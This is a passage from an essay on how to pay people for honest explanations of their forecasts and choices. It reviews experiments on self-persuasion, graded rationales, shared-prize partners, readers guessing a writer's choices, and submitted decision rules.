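Pay for persuasion can also change what writers believe. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) compares several experiments on this, including *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy and colleagues, 2020), in which 900 online participants gave financial advice and were offered a commission for recommending a particular asset. Some learned about the commission before they reviewed the assets, and others afterwards. The share who believed that their client would prefer the asset with the commission was about 34 percentage points higher among those who learned about it first. Advisers who already know about the commission can look for merits in that asset, which is harder once they have formed a view. But the advisers earned nothing for stating their beliefs accurately, so some may have been defending their advice rather than reporting what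 they thought.

Schwardmann and colleagues did pay for accurate beliefs when they surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debaters knew the topic, the two sides held the same average beliefs about relevant facts, such as how many people in the United Kingdom saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free travel area. After the 15 minutes, their beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that suited it. The two sides also came to differ by 5.9 points in how likely they thought teams arguing for the motion were to win in other rooms. Donations to charities connected with the topic did not clearly change before the debate.

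Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros did not remove the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides, and an hour of listening to the other side narrowed it only slightly. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory experiments, so the laboratory results probably exaggerate what happens when experienced people argue about ordinary topics. More experienced debaters also shifted their factual beliefs less. But debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side scored higher, which suggests that believing one's own case helps to convince a judge.

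The debaters changed their minds about facts, not about why they had made an earlier judgement. Still, Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to debaters putting more work into arguments for their own side, and a forecaster who spends ten minutes arguing for 0.7 does the same. She may come away surer of her forecast and convinced that 2017 was the reason for it. In that case, her dishonest justification has become a rationalisation. The payer should therefore collect the forecast and her account of what she was thinking before mentioning any reward for persuasive writing. This will work less well with regular participants, who know that the reward is coming.

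### Trained graders

Trained graders with a good rubric might do better than investors and policymakers, but they would at least have to agree with one another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons programmes, the US intelligence agencies set standards for analytic reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203. *Better together* describes a test of whether assessors who apply these standards give similar grades. Individual assessors agreed poorly despite training and calibration. Combined grades from groups had good to excellent reliability, and the researchers recommended at least three assessors per report. They used hypothetical cases and expected real ones to be harder.

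Van Gelder (2019), one of the researchers, points out in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that the official rating method also uses three assessors, although somewhat differently, and that outsiders don't know how reliable it is in practice. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.

When a single grader scores a rationale, the writer's pay depends partly on luck. Averaging several graders' scores reduces this because their individual quirks partly cancel out. Suppose 40 per cent of the variation in one grader's scores reflects real differences between texts. By the standard formula, the share for an average of three graders is 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 67 per cent.

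Greater agreement does not make honesty pay, however. Suppose the honest account of the hunch deserves 5 under the rubric and the invented analysis deserves 8, and each grader's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The invented analysis gets the higher score about 76 per cent of the time with one grader, and about 89 per cent of the time with averages of three. The extra graders make the scores more accurate, but the rubric measures the quality of the analysis, and the invented analysis is better. Adding a criterion for truthfulness would not help much, since the graders would have to guess whether the forecaster had thought of 2017 in time.

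### Prizes for changing the judge's mind

Instead of using a rubric, a judge could offer a prize to whoever changes her mind. For example, if she thinks a launch is unlikely, she might offer $10,000 for the essay that shifts her estimate furthest. Contestants would gain nothing by ticking off items on a checklist, and a judge who cares about being right has a reason to resist bad arguments. But the prize gives contestants much the same incentive as Barron and Fries's advisers who wanted a high estimate, so a contestant whose real reasons support the judge's existing view can't win by stating them.

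A large prize also tempts people to lie more than a few dollars for a good grade does. Suppose a contestant has a 5 per cent chance of winning $10,000 with her real reasons and a 15 per cent chance with a more striking invented story. Lying then raises her expected winnings by $1,000. The studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled offered at most $50 for a lie, so their finding that larger sums barely matter may not hold for a prize this large.

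In the debating competitions that Schwardmann and colleagues studied, speakers compete to persuade, although the adjudicators rank and score them instead of reporting whether a speech changed their minds. The organisers assign each debater a side, so nobody takes a speech as the speaker's own reasons for holding a view. Essay contests usually don't assign sides, so readers may assume that the winner believes the essay and reached its conclusion through the reasoning it describes. Organisers could avoid this misunderstanding by asking for the strongest case for a launch instead of the contestant's own reasons.

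Contest organizers could also let contestants see rival entries. When Barron and Fries showed advisers a competing account that fitted the company's results well, the advisers wrote better-fitting accounts and slanted their claims less. Such rivalry, or a paid opponent, may discourage exaggerated conclusions, but it doesn't put similar pressure on contestants to reveal how they reached them.

### When judged quality is worth paying for

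Paying for judged quality makes sense when the payer wants a good argument and doesn't mind how the writer arrived at it. Organisers who want to know what bears on a missile launch lose nothing if the forecaster looked up what happened in 2017 after choosing her number. They should ask for the best considerations on each side, so that she can answer well without pretending that they influenced her forecast. Paying this way is safest when readers can check the argument step by step and the writer gains nothing from the conclusion they reach, and neither was true for Barron and Fries's investors.

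Grading can also keep out careless work. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), supporters and many critics of the intelligence standards agree that they raise the minimum quality of analysis, if not the maximum. A payer can get this benefit by setting a pass mark and paying the same fee for every rationale that reaches it. If the fee is $5 and the pass mark is 4, the honest account of the hunch and the invented analysis both earn $5, so the forecaster gains nothing by inventing. If the pass mark is 6, only the invented analysis earns the fee, so she gains $5 by inventing, compared with $3 at $1 a point. The pass mark therefore has to be low enough for a plain account of a hunch to reach it. Graders could check that she answered the question and described her steps in order, without judging how impressive her reasons were.

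A payer who wants both honest accounts and strong arguments can hire different people for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives in the first. The organisers could pay the forecaster a flat fee to describe how she reached 0.7, and pay someone else by the point to write the best case for and against a launch. Nobody would then be paid by the point to explain their own forecast. This costs more, and the forecaster still has to trust that admitting to a hunch won't count against her when the organisers decide whom to invite back.

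## Paying through a partner who acts on the message

A grader who believes an invented analysis usually loses nothing. The payer can instead send the rationale to a partner who faces the same decision, and pay both according to how well they do. The partner then has a reason to read carefully. The writer has no reason to steer him towards an answer she thinks is wrong, which some of Barron and Fries's advisers did.

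### Two partners, one prize

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, used this idea to collect written accounts of how people reason in games. In one game, each team picks a number from 0 to 100, and the team closest to two-thirds of the average of all teams' numbers wins. Penczynski (2015), in *Persuasion*, describes the procedure, which 84 people followed in a laboratory at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London:

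1. The computer pairs each participant with a random partner in the room.
2. Each partner enters a suggested number and writes one message of any length to explain it. Neither can see what the other is writing.
3. The computer delivers both suggestions and both messages at the same moment.
4. Each partner decides alone on a final number, which may differ from the suggestion.
5. The computer picks one of the two final numbers at random, and that number counts for the team. If it wins, the partners split £20 equally.

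Participants read in the instructions that the message was "your only chance to convince your partner". Both partners wrote at the same time, so neither could borrow the other's reasons.

The random draw gives each partner a stake in what the other decides. Suppose the forecaster and a partner answer the missile question this way, with "launch" and "no launch" as the only answers, and each earns V dollars if the team's answer is right. She thinks she has a probability q of being right and that her partner has a probability r. If her message makes him more likely, by an amount Δ, to switch to her answer when they disagree, she can expect it to earn her

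½ × V × Δ × (q − r).

The factor of one half appears because his answer counts only half the time. With V = $10, Δ = 0.5, q = 0.7 and r = 0.5, a convincing message is worth 50 cents to her, so she gains by giving reasons he can follow. If she thinks he is more likely to be right than she is, the message's value to her is negative, and she does better by telling him to ignore her.

One participant in the number game suggested 77, admitted that there was no logic behind it and offered to take the partner's advice. The partner had suggested 23, reasoning that most people would choose small numbers, perhaps 30 to 40, and that the team should aim for two-thirds of that. The first participant switched to 27. A grader would have given the admission a poor mark, but because the two shared a prize, it was sensible for the participant to warn the partner not to take 77 seriously.

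Shared pay can also give the forecaster a reason to name her source. Suppose she took her answer from a teammate whose forecast her partner has also seen. If she presents it as her own view, her partner may count the teammate's opinion twice, which could reduce what they both earn. She wouldn't have this reason to mention the teammate if she were paid by a grader's points.

### What the messages revealed

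A number alone reveals little about the reasoning behind it. A player might choose 33 because she expects the others to average 50 and takes two-thirds of that. She might instead expect careless players to average 75, reason that players who anticipate this will choose 50, and take two-thirds of that. Or she might just like the number. Economists call the number of such steps a player's level of reasoning, with level 0 meaning no steps.

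Burchardi and Penczynski worked out from the messages where people's reasoning began. Participants' starting beliefs about what level-0 players would choose did not differ significantly from 50, and almost 60 per cent of the players at higher levels started from exactly 50. Burchardi and Penczynski also estimated that about a third of participants played without any strategy. The numbers these participants chose were not spread evenly across the range, although theorists often model such players as choosing at random.

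Eight research assistants separately judged the level of reasoning that each message clearly showed, and at least six of them gave the same answer for 90 per cent of the messages. But the prize did not always produce a full account. Penczynski reports that six of the 84 participants sent nothing, and that the lowest and highest plausible readings of a player's level were the same for only 50 players.

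The messages had even less substance when 138 Cornell University students played a quiz about the dates of historical events under the same rules. The messages averaged 76 characters, and more than half contained no fact that would help to date the event. Shared pay gives people a reason to pass on what they know, but many of these students probably knew little that would help.

### Whether the arrangement changes the decision

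Having a partner, or having to justify themselves to one, may change how people reason, which is a problem for a payer who wants to know how they normally reason. Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski (2022), in *Does communicating within a team influence individuals' reasoning and decisions?*, tested for this effect by randomly assigning 750 students in England to four groups, each of which added one element of the design.

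| Group | Students | Shares a prize with a partner | Suggests a decision to the partner | Explains it in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 196 | No | No | No |
| Silent team | 190 | Yes | No | No |
| Suggestion only | 184 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggestion and message | 180 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every student did three tasks. In one, they guessed the colours of five cards drawn from a deck of 36 green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown cards. The best answer is green all five times, but in most groups the most common answer included only two greens, as if the guesses should resemble the deck. In another, students divided 120 troops among six battlefields, trying to outnumber an opponent on as many as possible. The third was an auction for an item whose exact value neither bidder knew, where a careful bidder offers well below her own estimate.

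Arad and colleagues compared the decisions students made before receiving anything from a partner. They found no significant differences among the four groups in the card and battlefield tasks. In the auction, students who sent only a suggestion made lower, more sophisticated bids than those who worked alone, but students who also wrote a message did not. Arad and colleagues treat this result as an outlier, which seems right because comparing every pair of groups on three tasks takes at least 18 tests, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong.

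The experiment could have missed small effects, but it was large enough to detect the improvements students made after reading their partners' messages. It would probably have detected another effect of that size.

The result is a little surprising, because in the studies that Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled, people who explained their thoughts during a task did better than people who worked in silence. Perhaps Arad and colleagues' students made their decision first and thought about the message afterwards. Writing the message would then not have affected the decision, but students would have had more room to rationalise it. Arad and colleagues tested whether having to explain their choices changed what students chose, but not whether the explanations were true.

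### Who changes whose mind

The writer would have little reason to give sound arguments if the partner believed whatever sounded good. Penczynski's results are fairly encouraging here. In the number game, 22 players received a lower number from a partner who had reasoned at a higher level, and 19 of them moved towards it. Another 22 received a higher number from a partner who had reasoned at a lower level, and only nine moved towards it, mostly by a small amount. A general wish to agree with one's partner could not explain that difference.

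He found a similar result in a game where one team hides a treasure in one of four places and another team looks for it. When partners disagreed, 15 of the 35 players whose partner was at a higher level adopted the partner's suggestion, compared with three of the 35 whose partner was at a lower level.

More sophisticated players moved more towards a less sophisticated partner when the two had very different starting beliefs. Penczynski suggests that they were learning how ordinary opponents think, which helps in a game where the aim is to predict them. Even a poorly reasoned rationale can therefore be useful to a partner as evidence of how people reason, but only if it is honest.

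Arad and colleagues found that better suggestions helped students more when they came with written reasons. In the card task, a partner with a better suggestion made students about 63 percentage points more likely to improve their answer than a partner whose suggestion was only as good as their own. Messages added another 27 points in that task, and 17 and 18 points in the other two. They did not make students significantly more likely to follow a partner whose suggestion was worse.

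In the history quiz, messages with more relevant facts or a narrower range of dates were more persuasive, but final answers were on average only about a year closer to the truth than the suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. One question asked when Copernicus was born. One student suggested 1456 but wrote of having "absolutely no idea". The partner suggested 1630, saying that most of Copernicus's work dated from the 1650s and 1660s, and the first student switched to 1630. Penczynski gives the correct answer as 1543, but that is the year Copernicus died. He was born in 1473, so the student's error grew from 17 years to 157. The partner's message was wrong, although it was probably sincere and was more specific than the first student's.

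Penczynski acknowledges that he cannot tell whether people understood the better arguments or deferred to them because they looked elaborate. This matters to a payer because a writer can look authoritative without reasoning well.

### Explaining to a stranger

In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026) tested a one-way version of the scheme on a much larger scale. Participants called orators recorded more than 6,900 spoken explanations of their answers to 15 questions about finance. One question asked whether savings that earn 1 per cent interest would buy more, less or the same after a year of 2 per cent inflation. Other participants answered the same questions, then saw one orator's answer, and sometimes also heard the explanation, before answering again.

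The instructions in Graeber, Roth and Schesch's *Annotation Scheme and Survey Instructions for "Explanations"* (2025) promised each speaker $6 for taking part and a one-in-ten chance of being eligible for a further $10. An eligible speaker won the $10 if a randomly chosen listener answered a randomly chosen question correctly. Listeners could also win $10 for a correct answer, and they knew how the speaker's bonus worked, so they had no reason to suspect the speaker of trying to mislead them.

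In 2024, Graeber and colleagues wrote that listening to explanations "strongly" improved accuracy overall. In 2026 they wrote only that it somewhat improved average accuracy, and they stressed how much the effect varied. The figures in this table come from the 2024 version and cover listeners who saw an answer that differed from their own.

| Listener's situation | Switched after seeing only the answer | Switched after also hearing the explanation |
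|---|---|---|
| Listener wrong, speaker right | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Listener right, speaker wrong | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Explanations helped people who were wrong to recognise a right answer, but on average they did not help people who were right to reject a wrong one. This was so even though a bad argument gives the listener something to object to, which the answer alone does not. Graeber and colleagues classed 51 per cent of the arguments that listeners heard for wrong answers as fallacious and fewer than 5 per cent as sound. For right answers, about 56 per cent were sound.

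Their question about investment funds shows how a false argument can persuade listeners. After fees, active funds, whose managers pick investments, don't systematically beat passive funds, which follow the market. Of the speakers who thought they do, 57 per cent argued that active managers can react quickly to changes in the market. This sounds expert, and a listener who doesn't know the evidence on fund performance has little basis for rebutting it. Among listeners who started with the right answer, hearing this argument raised the share who switched to the wrong one by more than 20 percentage points.

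Graeber and colleagues estimate that differences in what they call richness account for about 60 per cent of the advantage that explanations gave to true answers. They had a language model, GPT-4, score each transcript from 0 to 10 for how detailed, well structured, nuanced and suited to the question it was. Explanations of right answers scored higher, and listeners followed richer explanations more often whether or not the answer was right. So true answers spread better mainly because the people who gave them usually explained them more fully, not because listeners spotted errors. A false answer with an equally full explanation could spread in the same way. The flat average for false answers may combine thin explanations that put listeners off with rich ones that persuaded them.

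In a further experiment, Graeber and colleagues themselves varied how richly the explanations were worded. Richer wording made listeners more likely to follow an explanation, even among explanations that human annotators judged to contain identical arguments. This partly answers the question Penczynski had to leave open, because elaborate presentation persuaded people without better reasoning.

Most of the effect carries over to writing. In the 2024 version, people who started with the wrong answer and read a transcript got 62 per cent of the benefit of hearing the recording. Telling people the speaker's confidence as a percentage made no significant difference to whom they followed.

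### The confident writer with poor reasons

Graeber and colleagues warn that richness may go with truth only because their speakers had no reason to push a wrong answer. They add that the relationship could reverse when people gain by persuading, and that conspiracy theories can be very rich. But even a writer who shares her partner's interests may want to persuade him more strongly than her real reasons would.

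Suppose the forecaster has a hunch that there will be no launch, and she puts the probability that she is right at 0.7. If she tells her partner that it is a hunch, he will switch to her answer in one disagreement out of five. If she gives the 2017 launch as her reason, he will switch in half of them. The invented reason raises the chance of persuading him by 0.3, so with V = $10, her expected gain from using it is 1.5 × (0.7 − r) dollars under the formula.

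The value of inventing a reason now depends on how accurate she thinks her partner is. If she thinks he is only guessing, r is 0.5 and the invented reason is worth 30 cents to her. If she thinks he is as good a forecaster as she is, it is worth nothing, because he is as likely to be right as she is when they disagree. If she thinks he is right 80 per cent of the time, it costs her 15 cents, and she should admit to the hunch. The design therefore rewards a writer for admitting uncertainty she recognises, but not for admitting that she can't explain an answer she is sure of. Overconfident people will think they have the most to gain from inventing reasons.

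The participants who admitted to having no logic or no idea didn't trust their own answers, so they had nothing to lose by admitting it. We can't infer from their honesty what someone with a strong hunch would write.

A gain of thirty cents may not be enough to overcome a dislike of lying, but with a prize of $1,000 each, the gain is $30. The lie may also feel more acceptable than misreporting a die roll, because the forecaster believes it will lead her partner to the right answer and earn him money. If her hunches are good, the two of them will win more often with the invented reason than without it, and the payer will reward a false rationale in full.

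Graeber and colleagues' experiment offers little evidence about this temptation, because so little money was at stake. Only one speaker in ten was eligible for the bonus, and only one of the 15 questions counted. Explanations raised the chance of a correct answer by 13 percentage points for listeners who started wrong, and an increase of that size was worth less than one cent per recording to the speaker. The speakers probably explained themselves because they were asked to. The instructions also asked for an explanation that "helps the other participant select the correct answer", so a speaker who guessed the answer and then thought of a good argument for it would have been following them.

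Penczynski argues that the partners' reactions support his coders' judgements, since the messages coders rated as more sophisticated were also the ones that changed people's decisions. This is good evidence that the messages contained real arguments, but it isn't evidence that those arguments had led the writers to their numbers, because an argument invented afterwards could persuade a partner equally well.

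The payer could make honest hunches more persuasive by showing the partner the forecaster's record. If he could see that she had been right on 70 per cent of her past questions, "I had a hunch" might convince him almost as often as the story about 2017, and she would gain little by inventing the story. The record would have to come from the payer because a forecaster could exaggerate her own, and the finding that stated confidence made no difference suggests that listeners may discount a number the speaker chose. Penczynski's quiz can't show whether a credential would work better, because only about 1 per cent of the messages mentioned one.

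The payer could also show the partner only the forecaster's answer and track record, not her account of her reasons. The forecaster would then have no motive to make the account more convincing, but she would also lose the reward for making it full and clear. A compromise is to have her describe how she reached her answer before she learns that she will have a partner, then let her write him a separate message. She could make her best case in the message, and nobody would mistake it for a record of her thinking. But regular participants would soon learn to expect a partner, just as they would learn to expect a reward for persuasive writing.

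## Paying when a reader can reproduce the writer's choices

A forecaster who shares a prize with her reader wants him to reach the right answer, so a borrowed argument can serve her better than her real one. The payer can avoid this by asking the reader to guess her answers to the missile question and several similar ones from her description of how she decided, rather than answer the missile question himself. It then no longer matters whether her answers were good, and an impressive argument that had nothing to do with them may lead him to guess wrong.

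### Five choices and a stranger

Arrieta and Nielsen (2024), in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, used this idea to study whether people rely more on explicit rules when choices get harder. In their main experiment, 1,508 people each made 25 choices between two lotteries. Depending on the group, every lottery had two, three or ten possible prizes. Participants could click buttons to see each lottery's average payment, its variance (a measure of how spread out the prizes are), its lowest prize, its highest prize and the chance of winning the highest prize. The rest worked as follows:

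1. At a random point between rounds 10 and 25, the computer asks the writer for a message to another participant "describing how you made your last five decisions".
2. A stranger reads the message, sees the five pairs of lotteries and guesses which one the writer chose in each.
3. The computer picks one of the five guesses at random. If it is right, the writer and the reader each earn $5.

The writer's expected bonus is therefore $5 times the share of the reader's guesses that are right. If the reader gets three out of five right, the writer can expect $3.

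The request for a message has to be a surprise because a writer who expected it could change how she chose. Only one choice by one randomly drawn participant paid out, so picking the less attractive lottery usually cost well under a cent in expectation. Someone who knew about the message could have picked the lottery with the higher minimum every time, said so in one line and collected $5. Her message would be truthful, but the payer would learn only how people choose when they know they will have to explain their choices.

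The other safeguards, which writers know about in advance, stop them from simply passing on their answers. Writers can't look back at their past menus while they write, so they can't copy out their choices. Readers see the five menus in a new order, so a message like "the second, then the first, then the second again" is useless. The computer also relabels the two lotteries within each menu, so "I took lottery one in the fourth round" doesn't help either.

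A drawback of relabelling is that some people may really have chosen a lottery because of where it was on the screen, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers seem to have done with stockings. A writer who noticed this and admitted it would give her reader nothing he could use to reproduce her choices.

The safeguards would also be harder to apply to forecasts. A forecaster can easily remember that she expected no missile launch, and if she writes that down, the reader will guess her answer without learning anything about her reasoning. Organisers would need many similar questions with few memorable details.

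### How much the messages helped

Arrieta and Nielsen recruited 963 readers, who each made guesses about three writers. A reader can often guess a choice that nearly everyone would make, so some readers saw the messages and others didn't, and the main results cover only the menus on which writers disagreed most.

| Possible prizes in each lottery | Correct guesses without the message | Gain from the message | Gain in the share of writers whose choices the reader guessed perfectly |
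|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 56% | 4.6 points | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 53% | 12.0 points | 14.2 points |

With ten prizes, a message raised the writer's expected bonus by 60 cents on these menus. With two prizes, it raised the bonus by about 12 cents, so writers earned little more than they would have for a blank page. Even with ten prizes, readers still got about one guess in three wrong. Because every writer had the same bonus, the experiment can't show whether the money made descriptions more accurate or honest.

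Paying a writer when a reader can reproduce her choices has an advantage over paying for a grader's approval or a listener's agreement, because she gains nothing by sounding expert unless her words help the reader predict what she did. Longer messages were no more useful to readers than shorter ones.

An experiment with charities gave similar results. Arrieta and Nielsen had 1,000 people choose repeatedly from either two or six unnamed charities, each described by nine features such as location and the share of money spent on administration. The 708 readers guessed between two charities, one the writer had chosen and one she had not, so a random guess would be right half the time in both groups. Messages raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points when the writer had chosen from two charities and by 14.7 when she had chosen from six. The difference was only marginally significant, but it was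 somewhat larger among writers who were asked for a message in round 10 or later, after more time to develop a rule.

Arrieta and Nielsen also gave GPT-4 the lottery messages and asked it which lottery each writer would have chosen. As with human readers, the messages helped GPT-4 more when the lotteries had ten prizes. A payer could use a language model to test a description on thousands of menus, which would be expensive with people.

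A writer's pay also depends on whether her reader applies her description consistently. If he misapplies it on one menu in ten, she loses 50 cents even if the description is perfectly accurate. In *Procedural Decision-Making in Response to Complexity*, Arrieta and Nielsen (2025) planned to test readers' consistency by having 2,000 new participants apply the old descriptions to 20 menus, some of them repeated. In a second registration under the same title (2025), they report that these readers contradicted themselves significantly more often when the lotteries had more prizes.

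They then noticed that the test was flawed because the simpler lotteries were always the kind that the writer had in mind. Readers had applied descriptions of two-prize choices to lotteries with two and ten prizes, and descriptions of ten-prize choices to lotteries with ten and twenty. In a new test with 3,300 people, both sets of lotteries differ from the kind the writer described. For example, readers apply descriptions of two-prize choices to lotteries with three and thirteen prizes. If descriptions work badly outside the setting in which people wrote them, a payer can't use unfamiliar menus to check them without also penalising honest writers.

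### A false rule that earns full pay

A writer might choose the lottery with the lower variance every time but write "I took the higher minimum" because she thinks that sounds more sensible. The table shows five menus she might have faced and a sixth that she did not face. In the first five, each lottery pays one of two prizes with equal probability.

| Menu | Lottery A | Lottery B | Higher minimum | Lower variance |
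|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 or $6 | $1 or $12 | A | A |
| 2 | $2 or $15 | $5 or $9 | B | B |
| 3 | $3 or $10 | $6 or $7 | B | B |
| 4 | $7 or $8 | $2 or $16 | A | A |
| 5 | $5 or $11 | $4 or $14 | A | A |
| 6 | $4 or $14, equally likely | 10% chance of $2, 90% chance of $10 | A | B |

The reader follows the false rule and guesses all five choices correctly, so the writer and reader both earn $5, the same as if the writer had told the truth.

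More menus like the first five would not expose her, because the two rules lead to the same choice on every menu of this kind. If A has the higher minimum, B must have the higher maximum, since otherwise nobody would want B. Both of A's prizes then lie between B's, so A also has the lower variance.

The forecaster can exploit the same weakness. She answers "no" to five questions about rare events because she feels that nothing will happen, but writes that she looked up how often such events occur. Her feeling and the method she describes both lead to "no" each time, so her reader guesses all five answers correctly.

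Arrieta and Nielsen's data suggest that such coincidences are common. They checked whether each writer's five choices fitted any of five simple rules, such as always taking the higher minimum or the lower variance. Between 35 and 44 per cent of writers fitted at least one, depending on the number of prizes. But someone choosing at random has a 1 in 32 chance of matching any given rule five times in a row. The chance of matching at least one of the five rules is therefore up to 16 per cent, so some of the writers who fitted a rule had probably never used it.

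### Menus on which the rules disagree

The two rules pick different lotteries from the sixth menu because its probabilities are unequal. Lottery A has the higher minimum but a variance of 25, compared with about 6 for B. A writer who cares about variance takes B, but a reader who believes she went by the minimum guesses A. If this menu replaces one of the first five, lying lowers her expected pay by $1.

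In practice the penalty will be smaller, because people don't follow their own rules perfectly. If the rules disagree on a share d of the menus, and the writer follows her real rule a share a of the time, the false rule costs her

$5 × d × (2a − 1).

About 40 per cent of Arrieta and Nielsen's writers chose inconsistently at least once when two of their menus were repeated. If all writers were equally consistent, a would be about 0.87, and a liar would lose about 74 cents if one menu in five were separating. If a were 0.5, a writer would effectively be choosing at random, and she would lose no money by giving a false account, whatever the menus.

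The payer has to include the separating menus before asking for the message. If the writer first sees them afterwards, she can choose whatever fits her story, which costs her almost nothing when the choices pay little. For the forecaster, a separating question might be about an event that happens in most years but feels unlikely. She would answer "no" if she followed her hunch and "yes" if she used the historical record.

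Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, shows why disagreement between rules matters. In this model, people switch among simple weighted rules. The share choosing an option is the total weight of the rules favouring it divided by the total weight of the rules favouring either option. If minimum and variance are the only rules, everyone should choose A in menu 1 whatever the weights, so those choices reveal nothing about the weights. If 30 per cent choose A in menu 6, the weights must be in the ratio 3 to 7. Seror proves that the data can determine the weights of a whole library of rules if enough of the rules switch sides across enough menus.

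That result is about how common each rule is across many choices, and it depends on the researcher having listed the right rules. A payer checking one writer's account must also have listed the right rules. Menu 6 can show that she didn't go by the minimum, but it can't rule out a third rule that nobody thought of and that also picks B.

### When the honest description predicts badly

Some true accounts earn less than false ones. A writer who chose by instinct might report, "I went with my gut." That tells the reader almost nothing, so he will guess her choices correctly about 54 per cent of the time and she can expect $2.70. If she notices afterwards that she took the safer-looking lottery in four of the five menus, she can write "I took the safer one" and expect $4. The payment rule isn't even weakly truthful for her, because she gains $1.30 by presenting a pattern in her choices as the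 way she made them.

A reader's successful guess shows only that the writer's description fits the choices. The description may even be a sincere rationalisation, since the pattern is real. Arrieta and Nielsen, however, take the successful guesses as evidence that people are aware of their procedures, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson argued.

An account can also help a reader predict the writer's choices while leaving out the decisive reason for them. Suppose the forecaster copied all her answers from a cautious teammate. "I copied my teammate" is true but useless to a reader who can't see the teammate's answers. "I usually expect things to stay as they are" lets the reader predict her answers very well, because it describes the habits of the teammate she copied. The organisers can correct this by showing the reader everything the forecaster saw, including the teammate's answers, so that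 the most useful thing she can report is that she copied.

It is harder to get people to admit that they chose on a hunch. The payer would have to offer $4 for "I don't know" to match what the gut chooser could earn with her invented rule. But readers of messages about ten-prize lotteries were right only about 65 per cent of the time, which earns the writer $3.25 on average, so many people who did have a rule would also take the $4.

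Arrieta and Nielsen suggest that messages may have helped so little with two-prize lotteries because people chose by instinct. On this view, people turn to rules when there is too much to take in, and rules are easier to put into words than instinct. Arrieta and Nielsen also acknowledge that people may always use rules, but simpler ones when choices are complex.

Difficult choices might also just make people more aware of how they choose. Arrieta and Nielsen argue against this partly on the grounds that the groups chose differently. For example, 48 per cent of people with ten-prize lotteries chose a clearly inferior lottery at least once, compared with 19 per cent of those with two-prize lotteries. This is weak evidence, because the same way of choosing could produce more mistakes when there are more prizes to compare. Stronger evidence is that writers facing complex choices didn't expect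 their readers to guess any better.

The buttons may have contributed too. People clicked them more often when lotteries had more prizes, and the buttons gave them ready-made terms for describing their choices. Arrieta and Nielsen accept that this information probably influenced how people chose. The charities had no such buttons, though people saw a list of features.

### Letting the stated rule make the choices

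A payer can replace the reader with a computer that carries out the writer's rule, then pay the writer according to the result. If she states a rule she doesn't want to follow, her pay still depends on the choices it makes.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this with a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round a player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants designed strategies that then played for them. Most chose one of three simple strategies: always defect; Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move; and Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and defects from then on.

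A payer watching someone play against a constant cooperator couldn't tell whether they were using Tit-for-Tat or Grim. The two strategies differ only when the other player defects and then returns to cooperation, because only Tit-for-Tat forgives. Someone who submits Grim but would actually forgive may lose money when this happens. Romero and Rosokha (2023) trace the method of asking players to submit their strategies to work by the economist Reinhard Selten in 1967. The usual alternative is to infer strategies from people's moves.

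Halevy and Mayraz (2024), in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, let people choose whether to use a rule. Their 324 participants divided a budget among shares in two, three or six imaginary companies. Each company was equally likely to win, and only shares in the winner paid out. Participants made ten allocations one at a time and designed a rule to make another ten, with half doing these in the opposite order. They then chose either method for the last ten. One of the 30 allocations determined their pay. For the last ten, 67 per cent chose a rule (79 per cent of online workers and 49 per cent of participants in the university laboratory).

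Unlike a human reader, a computer applies a rule consistently, and the writer gains nothing by making the rule sound clever. But running a rule still can't distinguish between different reasons that lead to the same choices. Halevy and Mayraz note that spending the same amount on every company is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of one's payout. Both rules produce the same allocation at any share prices, so no test could show whether a participant had done a calculation or just split her money evenly.

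Designing a rule can also change the reasoning that the payer wants to record. Halevy and Mayraz's participants had to complete a tutorial with nine exercises before they could design one. They could decide how many companies to invest in, whether to buy equal numbers of shares or spend equal amounts, and whether to buy a minimum number of shares in every company first. Someone who wanted to keep a fixed percentage of the budget safe and put the rest into the cheapest company couldn't design that rule. The screen also showed what a rule would do in each of the ten problems, so even participants who had never had a rule could adjust one until they liked the results and end up with a good one.

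Some evidence suggests that the change in behaviour is small. In a first draft from 2010, Dal Bó and Fréchette reported that asking for strategies had negligible effects on how people played. Halevy and Mayraz found that participants were more likely to pick a rule for the last ten problems if their earlier rule closely fitted the allocations they made one at a time. They see this as a sign that the rules captured how people chose. It suggests that the rules suited them, but a rule can match someone's earlier choices without having produced them.

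Even if designing a rule changed nobody's behaviour, the payment would reward the rule a person wants to use next, not the one she used before. Suppose the organisers ask the forecaster for a rule that will answer her next 20 questions, and pay her for accuracy. If she thinks historical frequencies are more accurate than her hunches, she should submit a rule that uses them, even if she has never looked one up. The organisers would then know exactly how she reached those 20 forecasts, but not why she had earlier said 0.7 about North Korea.

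## Paying for reasons that improve a forecast

The forecaster's reasons for saying 0.7 can help other people even if nobody turns them into a rule, because they show the evidence behind her forecast. A payer can measure that help by checking whether someone else's forecast improved. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) designed a payment based on this improvement, which they call a deliberation mechanism.

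### Counting the same fact twice

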